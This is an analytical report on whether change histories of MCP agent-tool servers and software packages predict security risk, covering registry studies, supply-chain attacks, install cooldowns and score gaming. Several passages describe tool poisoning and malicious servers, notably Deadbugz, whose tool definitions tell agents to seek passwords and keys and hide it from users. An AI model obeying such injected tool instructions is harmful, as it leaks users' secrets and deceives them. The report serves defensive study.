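A finding means that some code matched a pattern. Kraishan did not run the servers or check whether an attacker could exploit them. To measure the scanner's errors, Kraishan inspected 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes, and judged 56% genuine.

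That average gives every class equal weight, but 1,373 of the 1,599 servers with a high-severity finding had one in the same class, code that leaves the server open on the network, for example by switching off authentication. In this class, 71% of the inspected findings were genuine. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have a real high-severity weakness. If false alarms are equally common among drifters and the rest, about 12% of the drifters in the example have one.

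These corrections depend on one person's judgements, and other scanners may be no better. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) cites a larger study of MCP scanners in which a manual check confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts.

The odds ratio therefore mostly reflects drift and loose network settings, and it provides no evidence about malicious vendors. The scanner looked for tool poisoning, in which a vendor hides instructions to the model in a tool's description, and found none in the 14,353 servers. Kraishan notes that it would have missed disguised instructions.

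### Could size or age explain the link?

Kraishan compared past drift with the code as it stood in August 2026. Some of the weaknesses may be older than the first change, so the comparison can't show that drift comes before weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that drift and weaknesses both reflect a poorly organised development process.

The odds ratio also takes no account of a server's size or age. Larger servers have more code in which a pattern can match, and their vendors may also publish more versions, which gives them more chances to change something. Invented figures show how this could produce a link by itself:

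| | Drifters | With a finding | Others | With a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large servers | 700 | 140 (20%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Small servers | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All | 900 | 148 (16%) | 1,100 | 92 (8%) |

Among both large and small servers, drifters have findings as often as others do, but the odds ratio for all servers together is about 2.2.

Kraishan's model includes size and age but not drift. Each 2.7-fold increase in the number of files nearly doubled the odds of a high-severity finding, and older repositories also had higher odds. Repositories with more GitHub stars had somewhat lower odds. Whether the vendor had updated the code in the previous 180 days, the model's nearest equivalent to a churn measure, made no significant difference.

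The model's pseudo-R² was 0.050, which means it fits only slightly better than a model that gives every server the same risk. Drift wasn't in the model, so the low figure isn't evidence against it. Adding drift seems the most useful next step with these data, because it would show how much of the 2.96 remains once size and age are held fixed.

### Past change and future change

Bharti used copies of the registry that his own software had saved to reconstruct 120 observations over 88.6 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. For each entry he computed a hash, a short code that in practice changes if any character of the text changes. A different hash at the next observation meant that the entry had changed.

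Of the 18,748 servers with enough observations, 75.2% did not change during the period, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

The same few servers keep changing, so the registry's overall rate of change is a poor guide to whether any one server will change. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes had fallen on random entries, about 36% of entries would have changed at least once in 30 days (1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰), but only about 12% did. A score that converted the daily rate into a probability this way would overstate the average server's chance of changing within 30 days about threefold.

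Past change predicted future change. Bharti split the period in two at 29 June. Of the servers that changed in the first part, 31.2% changed again in the second, compared with 4.4% of those that had not changed in the first. But this comparison covers only the 3,492 servers present from the start, which made up 18% of the registry by the end.

Bharti then tested a policy much like a volatility score:

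1. Rank all servers by how often they changed in the first 44 days.
2. Re-audit the top of the list.
3. Count how many of the servers that changed later were among those re-audited.

He repeated the test with a ranking based on the first 60 days. The table gives both results, with the 44-day figure first.

| Share of servers re-audited | Changers caught, among servers already listed | Changers caught, among all servers |
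|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 26% and 29% | 13% and 17% |
| Top 10% | 39% and 43% | 19% and 24% |
| Top 20% | 54% and 61% | 26% and 34% |
| Top 30% | 61% and 64% | 30% and 37% |

Among servers already listed at the time of the ranking, the top 5% included five to six times as many servers that later changed as a random 5% would. The result was much weaker among all servers, because about 51 of every 100 servers that changed after the 44-day mark had joined the registry since the ranking. The top 5% included 13 of the other 49.

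The result looks better when counting changes instead of servers, because the top 5% of servers made about 47% of the later changes. But a server that changes 20 times adds 20 to that count, even though the buyer has re-audited only one server.

When only description changes were counted, the top 5% of servers included 19% to 22% of the listed servers that later rewrote their description. Only 5.0% of servers had rewritten their description in the first 44 days, so an auditor who re-audits more than 5% has to choose the rest by some other rule.

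New entries also change most often. Bharti followed a group of servers that joined during the study and counted 20 changes per 1,000 servers per day in their first week, falling to 7 by the tenth. A ranking by past change therefore has no history to use when a server is most likely to change.

The registry's growth makes this worse. Afsar counted 16,548 servers on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August. By 24 October, Wang and colleagues counted 49,562 records in the registry's list of latest versions. Among the hosted entries in their sample with a retrievable history, 59% first appeared after late August.

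### Rechecking when the text changes

Bharti proposes detecting changes instead of predicting them. The auditor stores a hash of the exact text reviewed and compares it with the hash of the current text whenever a new copy of the registry arrives. If the hashes differ, the old review no longer counts and the auditor repeats it. The auditor also periodically reviews the whole catalogue to cover new entries and anything the hash check missed.

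Bharti measured how often descriptions changed and calculated the daily workload for about 19,000 entries. The last column shows this workload scaled up to the October count, assuming the rate of change per entry stays the same.

| Reason for review | Reviews per day, 19,000 entries | Reviews per day, 49,562 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Description hash changed | 39 | 100 |
| Whole catalogue, once a week | 2,700 | 7,100 |
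| Whole catalogue, once a month | 630 | 1,700 |

The hash check triggers about 1,200 reviews over 30 days, all of entries that have changed. Re-auditing the top 5% of servers once takes about 950 reviews, most of which would be of unchanged descriptions.

A single buyer would have far less to recheck, about one description every ten days for 50 servers that change at the registry's average rate.

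The method works on any text the buyer can copy. Bharti used it on registry descriptions, but a buyer could also hash the tool definitions that its own client downloads. This would catch Larkfield's added request that the model copy every message to an archive address.

Fixing the version number would not reveal a change in Larkfield's hosted code. *ProbeID* reports that 7 of 59 tools on 16 real servers changed their responses over eleven weeks, although the testers had fixed the version numbers. Four of these changes happened without a reinstall.

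A changed hash also doesn't show whether the change is harmful, so the workload depends on how many harmless edits vendors make. Inconsistent hashing can add false alarms. Bharti's first check raised 34 false alarms in 781 because his scanner had removed stray spaces before hashing and his check had not.

The auditor also needs a fresh copy of the registry. Bharti's scanner, which rates descriptions, had 747 live ratings for text that vendors no longer published, 4% of the total. About half of these were out of date when the scanner made them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry. Bharti runs the scanner as a commercial service, so he has a financial interest in content checks, but he released the data behind the re-audit test and others can repeat it.

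He also checked whether vendors edited their descriptions more often after his scanner had publicly flagged a server. They did not; flagged servers changed at 0.93 times the normal rate. But the data cover only 2,504 server-days (one server observed for one day). The registry's usual rate would produce about six changes in that many server-days, so two or three more or fewer would have given a very different ratio. Vendors also may not have noticed the flags. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether vendors would hide changes from a score that mattered to them.

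### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kraishan reports that 51.1% of servers changed, while Bharti reports 24.8%. Kraishan's figure excludes servers with only one version, which make up most of the registry, as a separate count by API Evangelist (2026) confirms. As a share of all 21,643 servers, Kraishan's figure falls to 21.0%, close to Bharti's. The match is partly coincidence, because Kraishan compared three fields over up to eleven months and Bharti compared whole entries over three months.

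Though the two also seem to differ on speed, their findings are compatible. Kraishan found that, among servers that changed at all, the median time to a first change was zero days, which fits Bharti's finding that entries change most in their first week. Kraishan concluded that a review done at installation describes, at the median, a server that had already changed the same day. That conclusion does not apply to most servers, because most did not change.

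The findings on age are harder to reconcile. Bharti found more change among new entries, while Kraishan reported more security findings in older repositories. Bharti measured the age of the entry and Kraishan the age of the repository, which can differ because a vendor can list an old repository for the first time. Even so, a volatility score would tend to rate newcomers as the riskiest, while the scanner findings would suggest that older projects are riskier.

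Age could also have affected Kraishan's odds ratio. A server listed ten months ago may be more likely to have drifted at least once than one listed last week, even if the newer one is changing faster. If older servers also have more findings, age may explain some of the link between drift and findings.

### Changes to the tools themselves

The registry holds no tool definitions, so neither Kraishan nor Bharti could see vendors change the definitions that the model reads. The planned Server Card, a file that hosted servers will provide about themselves, also leaves out tool lists (dsp-ant, 2026, *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)*). According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry leaves security scanning to package catalogues and marketplaces. It also has no list of incidents for researchers to use.

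Researchers have to run old versions of the software to see how its tools changed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 515 servers with 9,273 historical versions. By the latest version, vendors had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and removed another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. These servers averaged 18 versions each, while most servers in the registry have only one, so the results apply to vendors that update often. The figures also exclude packages that no longer ran.

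Liu and colleagues also measured how such changes affect agents. They built 201 tasks on 123 servers and had a language model alter the servers' tools in ways vendors commonly do. They told the model to keep the original functions working. Twelve AI models attempted the tasks on the original servers, again after three rounds of changes, and again after five. Another model graded each attempt from 1 to 10 on how well it met the task.

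| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

Newer models may cope better. GPT-5.4 itself recovered about half of the loss when Liu and colleagues gave it a memory of earlier work.

Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 on average and rewording a tool's description by 0.81, while removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13. Under Kraishan's categories, an addition would be harmless and a removal breaking. The reverse may be closer to the truth for an agent, which reads the whole list of tools before choosing one, as long as removals leave the main functions in place, as they did in this test.

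In one example, a tool that finds train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai originally accepted a city name. Its new description added that another tool could supply station codes. City names still worked, but the change led the agent to look up codes, search only one pair of stations and miss the other trains. The agent's grade fell from 10 to 5.

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test on 50 real historical versions. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the old ones, and the two Claude models also did worse with the old ones. Vendors making their tools worse over time would have produced the opposite result. More likely, the tasks suited the versions they were written for better than any others. Instructions that a buyer has tuned to one version of a tool would likewise suit other versions less well.

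Change history might therefore be a better guide to breakage than to security problems. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not test whether a vendor's earlier changes predict which tools will cause problems next.

### Servers that stop answering

A hosted server can also fail without any change to its entry. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. In the sample of Wang and colleagues, the number of unreachable servers rose from 40 to 119 out of 1,000 in one month. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which searched the internet directly for servers, lost contact with 193 of 464 (41.6%) within three days.

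These rates aren't directly comparable because Liu and colleagues counted a server that rejected their request as unavailable, and Wang and colleagues mostly did not. Some of the missing servers may also have come back. In Bharti's data, 885 entries vanished from the registry at some point but only 133 were missing at the end, and nearly all of those that returned were unchanged.

The registry gives little warning that a server has stopped working. Wang and colleagues found 86 servers that answered in October but gave no usable answer in November, and the registry still listed the same address for 78 of them.

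Locally installed servers have a similar problem. Afsar picked 400 at random from npm and tried once to start each without a password or key. Only 48.8% started, and 13.3% needed credentials. Another 37.5% failed for other reasons, though a few of those might have started on a second attempt.

Some of the 75.2% of entries that never changed are therefore probably abandoned. A pure volatility score would give them its best rating.

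### From servers to vendors

These studies scored servers, not vendors, though Bharti gives a few figures by publisher. About a quarter of the 11,900 publishers made at least one change during his study, and the ten busiest made 17.7% of all changes. He did not test whether a publisher's past changes to one server predict changes to its other servers.

One decision by a vendor can also change many servers at once. A July 2026 revision of MCP removed the opening exchange between client and server. Wang and colleagues found that 27 of 422 hosted servers began to support the new method between October and November, and 16 of those 27 shared one web domain. A score based on total changes would count what was probably one update 16 times, and a vendor with many servers would look volatile because of its size. An average per server would avoid this, but it could hide one volatile server among many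 stable ones.

Clustering of this kind also makes the evidence weaker than it would be with the same number of independent servers. When Wang and colleagues treated each server as independent, the 95% interval for the share that had switched was 4.4% to 9.1%. Grouping servers by domain widened it to 1.6% to 16.4%. Kraishan calculated the odds ratio's interval of 2.56 to 3.42 as if servers were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

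## Would the record have given warning of known attacks?

The record would not have given warning of most known attacks. Of six well-documented attacks, two on agent tools and four on ordinary open-source packages, only postmark-mcp had an unusual number of changes the day before. In the others, the warning signs were in the harmful release itself or in who published it, except in one case where there was no sign until people had used the tool for a while. These six attacks can show what a score would have missed, but not how many harmless vendors it would have flagged, which depends on how rare attacks are.

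### Attacks on agent tools

postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark had nothing to do with it. A developer had copied the company's own server and published it on npm under the same name. According to Koi, the security company that found the attack, the tool worked properly for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line, which sent a copy of every email to the developer.

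All fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp came out within about two days. The Hacker News' *First malicious MCP server found* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the harmful version to 17 September. A score based on releases per day would have ranked postmark-mcp very high, but it would also have flagged many harmless newcomers, since Bharti found that registry entries change most in their first week.

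Other volatility scores would have missed the attack. The developer used his real name, had a GitHub profile full of genuine projects and maintained 31 other packages, so a score for the whole publisher would have looked much more ordinary. The formula of Graves and colleagues counts a change that adds a single line as zero, so the harmful release would not have raised the score. The best clue was that Postmark had not published the package that used its name, and change history doesn't cover that.

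The attacker in the Deadbugz campaign didn't need to release a new version. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that offered to format and summarise text. It behaved normally for a client's first few calls, then began returning tool definitions with instructions for the agent to look for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user. The published code contained this behaviour before anyone connected, so its version history would have shown no change at the moment of the attack.

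The attacker tried to spread the server by making 23 proposals to other GitHub projects in 74 minutes on 10 August 2026. None had been accepted when Fogel reviewed them. The server counted calls separately for each client, so an auditor who made only one or two test calls would have seen only harmless definitions. A client that compared each new set of definitions with the approved one would have detected the switch. A careful reader of the public code could have found it earlier.

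### Changes of maintainer

The author of event-stream, a JavaScript library, had lost interest in it and in 2018 gave publishing rights to a volunteer who offered to help. The volunteer added a dependency (another package that the library loads), which later carried code to steal cryptocurrency. Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* notes that the attack went undetected for months. The project had been largely dormant, so a volatility score would have rated it among the safer packages.

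The attack on xz Utils, a compression library used in most Linux systems, took longer to prepare. A contributor spent more than two years sending useful changes and gradually took on much of the maintenance. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a long social-engineering campaign to win the maintainer's trust. The contributor's releases contained a hidden backdoor from February 2024, and an engineer investigating slow logins found it about five weeks later.

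The xz record probably looked better as the attack came closer, because a project with one overworked maintainer had gained a second, active one. Measures based on activity, such as Scorecard's Maintained check, could have improved as a result. A score that flagged new maintainers would have caught the change, but the flag would have had to stay open for a very long time.

### Stolen credentials

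When attackers take over a vendor's package, the change history before the attack is that of an honest vendor. LiteLLM is a Python package that connects software to many AI companies' services, and Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* says that even advanced coding agents depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing token (a password for automated uploads) to release two harmful versions. LiteLLM's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), reports no sign of compromise in the previous 20 versions.

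Accounts differ on how long the harmful versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure seems more reliable because PyPI runs the catalogue and publishes a timeline.

A week later, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a general-purpose JavaScript library for web requests with about 100 million downloads a week. The attacker had tricked the maintainer into running malware, according to post-mortem extracts posted on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list. UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* reports that the attacker released two harmful versions, which stayed online for just under three hours.

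### What a buyer could have seen

| Case | Changes before the attack | New maintainer | Warning sign in the harmful release | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Fifteen versions in about two days | No | One new line that sends mail to an outside address | 8 days to the public report |
| Deadbugz, 2026 | No change needed | No | None until after some use, then new tool definitions | About a day after the proposals |
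| event-stream, 2018 | Few, as the project was largely dormant | Yes, shortly before | A new dependency | Months |
| xz Utils, 2024 | Steady, useful work | Yes, over about two years | Files that were missing from the public repository | About five weeks |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Frequent releases | No | A release outside the project's usual process | 1 hour 19 minutes to the first report |
| axios, 2026 | Regular releases by an established maintainer | No, but the account's email address changed | A new dependency less than a day old, and no build record | About three hours |

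A vendor's general record changes slowly, but an attack can arrive in a single release. LiteLLM's volatility score would have been almost the same on 23 March, when every release was clean, as on 24 March, when two were compromised. A buyer could not have used a high score to decide which day to delay updating. Avoiding the vendor altogether would have meant giving up the tool because of an attack that lasted a few hours.

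Release-anomaly detection instead treats a vendor's past releases as a baseline and looks for a new release that departs from it. The axios release did so in several ways. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* reports that the release's only change was a new dependency, which the attacker had published less than 24 hours earlier, and that the usual record of how the project's build system had made the package was missing.

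A change count leaves out facts about a vendor that would have been relevant to a takeover. Dholakia and Jaff blame the LiteLLM attack on long-lived passwords stored in the build system and on a security scanner that the build downloaded without pinning its version. A buyer might have learned about such practices from a questionnaire or from Scorecard's Pinned-Dependencies check, but many projects that have never been attacked probably have the same weaknesses.

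### Looking for odd releases

Researchers have tried several baselines. Tanaka and colleagues summarise three of them:

- Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) look for unusual commits, using commit logs and information about the repository.
- Vu and colleagues (2021) compare the published package with the source code it supposedly came from.
- Sejfia and Schäfer (2022) identify malicious npm packages from features of the code and the package's metadata.

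Commit checks would have missed the attacks on LiteLLM, where no harmful code reached the main repository, and axios, where the attacker bypassed the project's build process. Comparing the published package with its source should work better in both cases. This comparison might have exposed the extra files in xz Utils too, but it would also raise false alarms, because release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks.

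*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the best recent numbers. It tested a rule that the JavaScript package manager pnpm has offered as an optional setting since November 2025, which refuses any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. Some projects publish through an automated system that leaves a signed record of where and how it built each release. An attacker who uploads a release with a stolen password often leaves no such record.

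Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, from 2018 to 2026, including those on LiteLLM and axios. The attacks involved 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. The rule flagged 17 of the 41, all in the five attacks where the package had published such evidence before. It flagged the axios releases but not the LiteLLM ones, because LiteLLM had no earlier evidence to compare them with.

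A larger census of npm malware advisories gave a lower figure. Of 1,654 attacked packages, 17.5% had earlier evidence, and the rule would have flagged at most 12% of 4,229 malicious versions. The rule can't detect the 119 malicious versions that attackers published through the projects' own automated systems. Attackers also had enough access to get 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence of their own.

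The rule gave false alarms on 60 of the 874 harmless releases (about 7%) within 90 days of the 12 known attacks. Of these, 56 were LiteLLM releases that lacked the signed records the project had started using after its attack. So a vendor that improves its security can set off more alarms, because its later releases are compared with the better practice.

In ordinary use, the rule blocked the latest version of 1.6% of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and 7.6% of 997 recently updated ones. Version 6.3.1 of the semver package caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version, and pnpm rejected it as a possible takeover. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories with the rule turned on, and 994 of them included an exception for this release.

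Watching for a new publisher would have helped with event-stream, but not with attacks that used stolen accounts. A check for accounts that had never published the package before missed all 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher Santos-Grueiro could identify, because the attackers had used existing accounts. Checking the account's email address as well caught both axios releases, but also raised 17 other alerts in 12 packages. An attacker could avoid the email check by not changing the address.

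Packages also often get new publishers for good reasons. In the histories of 815 packages from five catalogues, Santos-Grueiro found 217 alerts for a new publisher after removing those with a routine explanation. At least 68 of these were for npm packages that had moved from a personal account to automated publishing, which generally makes a takeover harder.

### Waiting before installing

With a waiting period, or cooldown, the buyer's software ignores every release younger than a set age, such as seven days, and keeps using an older one. This gives users and security companies time to find a harmful release before the buyer installs it. The rule needs only the release date, so the buyer doesn't have to judge which releases look odd, and the rule works equally well for vendors with no history.

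The evidence for waiting is much stronger than the evidence for scoring vendors. Santos-Grueiro's malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The table compares what each rule would have kept out:

| Rule | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 |
|---|---|
| Refuse weaker evidence | 17 |
| Wait one day | 36 |
| Wait seven days | 40 |
| Wait one day and refuse weaker evidence | 41 |

The removal times are partly estimates, and Santos-Grueiro assumes that the malicious releases carried no evidence. Well-documented attacks may also be the ones people caught quickly. In the larger census, 76% of malicious versions had a public advisory within a day, 83% within a week and 90% within 30 days. Those shares may be too low, because the catalogue often removes a release before its advisory appears.

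An earlier count supports this. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, reports that security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week.

Waiting would have helped in only some of the six cases. One day would have been enough for LiteLLM and axios. For postmark-mcp, a seven-day wait would have ended on 24 September, a day before Koi's report, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates to 25 September. Seven days would not have helped with event-stream or xz Utils, where the attackers had gained trust and their code stayed hidden for weeks or months.

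A buyer who waited a week before connecting to any new server would have avoided Deadbugz, because Fogel published the warning within about a day. Delaying new releases would not have helped a buyer who had already connected, because there was no new release to hold back.

A common objection is that waiting works only while other people don't wait. The blogger insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, doubts that it would still work if attackers expected their targets to update slowly. The LiteLLM case gives the objection some support, because Trend Micro says that the attack was discovered when a bug in the malware crashed a machine that had installed it. Someone therefore had to install the malware before it was found. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* adds that patient attackers may delay the harmful behaviour until the wait is over.

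But an attack can sometimes be discovered without a victim. Koi says its automated system flagged the harmful postmark-mcp version because its behaviour had changed. In an attack on telnyx, another Python package, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours and 42 minutes after upload. Waiting will probably remain useful as long as somebody scans new releases and the malware behaves in a way that a scanner can detect.

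### What waiting costs

The main drawback of a seven-day wait is that it delays security fixes, leaving the buyer exposed for another week if attackers are already using the flaw. *Original Sin of npm*, a 2026 study of how flaws spread between packages, attributes long exposure mainly to slow adoption of fixes rather than slow publication. It also cites a finding that 96% of downloads with known vulnerabilities happened when a fixed version was available. An extra week matters little to a buyer who usually updates months late, but it is the entire delay for one who would otherwise install fixes the same day.

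Most tools therefore make an exception for security fixes. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that update dependencies automatically, skip the wait for them by default. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) adds that some tools now lift the wait when somebody publishes an advisory against the version a project is stuck on. These exceptions depend on an advisory, so if a vendor repairs a flaw without announcing it, the fix waits like any other release.

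Most of the releases held back are harmless. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, reports that his company's seven-day rule blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and that the ones he checked were all normal. That is a very high false-alarm rate for a detector, but each false alarm only delays an install by a few days and requires no review.

A waiting period for new releases also works only if the package manager enforces it. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for building software, installed a malicious dependency that was 77 minutes old. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Unfinished Work in Package Security* that the project had set a seven-day wait, but its package manager was too old to support the setting and ignored it. Credentials stolen in the attack contributed to a malicious release of one of Nx's own products a week later.

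Waiting to update is still fairly new. Tanaka and colleagues found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot, from July 2025 to April 2026. Most set-ups with a general delay used seven days. Dependabot made three days the default in summer 2026.

Waiting before updating an agent tool helps only if the vendor ships the tool as a package. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version automatically, and a buyer who launches an MCP server that way is exposed in the same way. With a hosted tool, the buyer can't hold back new code or see whether the vendor has installed a compromised dependency. The buyer can at least ask whether the vendor pins its dependency versions and waits before updating them. After the attack, LiteLLM's developers said they would begin doing both.

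## Would vendors game a volatility score?

Vendors would probably game a volatility score once it affected their sales, because most of its signals are easy to change. The attackers described above didn't have to beat such a score, since none was in general use. If buyers relied on one, every vendor, including the honest ones, would have a reason to appear stable.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity" tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", in the original wording given by *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). He was talking about monetary policy, where some statistical relationships had broken down in the early 1970s, especially those involving measures that central banks had chosen as targets. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018),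 a repost of his later account, he says he meant the remark as a throwaway line.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) opens with the social scientist Donald Campbell's broader claim that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's version implies that change history would stop predicting incidents. Campbell's implies that vendors might also start to maintain their software worse.

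### When is it worth altering a signal?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features, and Contestant sees the rule and can change those features at a cost. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because children from homes with more books tend to do better at school. Parents can then improve their children's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

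Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains 2. Contestant changes a feature only if the change costs less than 2. For a vendor, the condition is:

cost of altering the signal < gain from the better score

Suppose a buyer clears vendors with at most 12 releases a year, and clearance is worth $3,000 to each vendor. Each release a vendor avoids costs it $500 in extra planning and delayed features.

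| Releases planned | Releases to avoid | Cost | What the vendor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $0 | Nothing |
| 15 | 3 | $1,500 | Cuts to 12 |
| 17 | 5 | $2,500 | Cuts to 12 |
| 18 | 6 | $3,000 | Nothing, as there is no net gain |
| 30 | 18 | $9,000 | Nothing |

Vendors that would have made 12 to 17 releases now all make 12, so the buyer can't tell them apart. The buyer could lower the limit to 7. A vendor planning 12 releases would then pay $2,500 to reach the new limit, while one planning 13 would need $3,000 and wouldn't bother. This restores the original dividing line, but vendors planning 8 to 12 releases, which were acceptable all along, now have to pay to meet the limit.

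If clearance were worth $10,000, each vendor would avoid up to 19 releases to get it. Even a limit of zero releases would then clear vendors that had planned 19, so no limit could separate vendors that had planned 12 from those that had planned 13.

In this example, the cost depends only on the difference between the prices of two positions, which Hardt and colleagues call a separable cost. They give an efficient method that comes close to the best possible rule for separable costs, but finding even an approximately best rule for costs in general is NP-hard, which in practice means too slow for large problems. They tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the cost estimates were wrong.

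### When the score changes the outcome

A published score can also change the risk itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed set of cases. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the cases depend on the model, and define the performative risk as:

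PR(θ) = E over Z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(Z; θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases after the model goes into use, and Z is one case, such as a vendor's signals and outcome. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction was, and E is the average.

Suppose 10% of a group of vendors would have an incident each year if nobody published a score. The buyer publishes a risk of 10%, observes the actual rate, and publishes that rate the next year. What happens depends on how vendors and buyers respond to the published risk, s:

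| Response | Actual rate | Published risk, year by year |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave, and the vendors can afford less testing | 10% + 0.2s | 10%, 12%, 12.4%, approaching 12.5% |
| Vendors test more | 10% − 0.2s | 10%, 8%, 8.4%, approaching 8.3% |
| Vendors fix everything after a bad score and relax after a good one | 10% − s | 10%, 0%, 10%, 0%, without end |

The first two sequences settle at a value that Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, where retraining no longer changes the model. They prove that retraining reaches such a point if the cases respond mildly enough to the model and the loss function is well behaved. Otherwise the model can keep changing forever, as in the third row. A stable score isn't necessarily useful. In the first row, the score correctly predicts a risk of 12.5%, but it caused a fifth of that risk.

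Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe a platform's ability to steer people through its predictions as performative power. A buyer who keeps scores in a private spreadsheet has very little of this power, but a registry that showed a score beside every server would have a lot, so vendors would gain the most by gaming the registry's score.

Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that strategic classification models each person's costs and gains, while performative prediction assumes only that behaviour shifts smoothly as the model changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that performative prediction goes beyond Goodhart's law, since predictions can fulfil themselves as well as fail.

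### What each signal would invite

No study has measured how agent tool vendors respond to a volatility score. Bharti's finding that flagged servers didn't change their entries more often is based on very little data. The table below is based on reasoning about what vendors would have to spend or give up to game the score.

| Signal | Honest vendor | Careless vendor | Attacker | Cost of the response |
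|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release count | Bundles small releases | Stops releasing | Needs one release or none | Little money, but users wait for fixes |
| Lines changed | Postpones clean-ups | Moves code to a hosted service | Adds one line | Low for a vendor that already hosts a service |
| Description edits | Leaves small errors alone | Lets the text go stale | Writes harmless text once | Almost nothing for the vendor, but agents misread the tool |
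| Host changes | Uses its own domain name, which can point to any host | Moves and gets flagged | Keeps the address if they control the server | The price of a domain name |
| Vendor age | Waits | Starts again under a new name | Prepares accounts early or steals an old one | Time, plus any users who don't follow |

A vendor can lower its score by bundling changes, because Graves and colleagues' formula gives many small changes more weight than one large one. If each release counts as one change, shipping ten 10-line edits together cuts the score by 80%. The bundle may be riskier to install, though, since Kamei and colleagues found that larger changes were generally more likely to introduce defects.

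Vendors can game relative churn too, by adding outside code. If a vendor copies 90,000 lines into a 10,000-line program, churn goes up that year, but from the next year on, the same amount of editing produces a tenth of the relative churn it did before.

Moving code to a hosted service would harm buyers the most. Larkfield, the invented vendor, could reduce its package to 50 lines that forward every request to its own server. The package would have a perfect record, while Larkfield could rewrite the server's code daily without outsiders seeing the changes. The buyer could also no longer freeze an approved version.

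Host changes are a better sign of one kind of takeover. An attacker who steals Larkfield's registry account but not its server has to publish a new address to redirect users. If honest vendors kept their addresses stable to improve their scores, such a change would be easier to spot, so this kind of gaming is partly welcome.

A vendor with a bad record can start again under a new name. This benefits the vendor if buyers trust an unknown vendor more than the old name, and if the gain exceeds the value of the users it loses. With a base rate of 5%, a vendor rated at 20% would benefit from being mistaken for an average newcomer. The buyer could remove this incentive by rating every newcomer at 20%, but that would penalize honest newcomers.

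A minimum age helps only if it is long. ClawHub is a public registry of skills, packages of instructions that tell an agent how to do a task, for the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw. It required publishers' accounts to be more than a week old. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), security researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February 2026, and nobody could have told those accounts apart from honest newcomers in advance. A one-year minimum would have delayed that campaign considerably, though the xz Utils attacker was willing to work for more than two years.

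### Delaying a security fix to look stable

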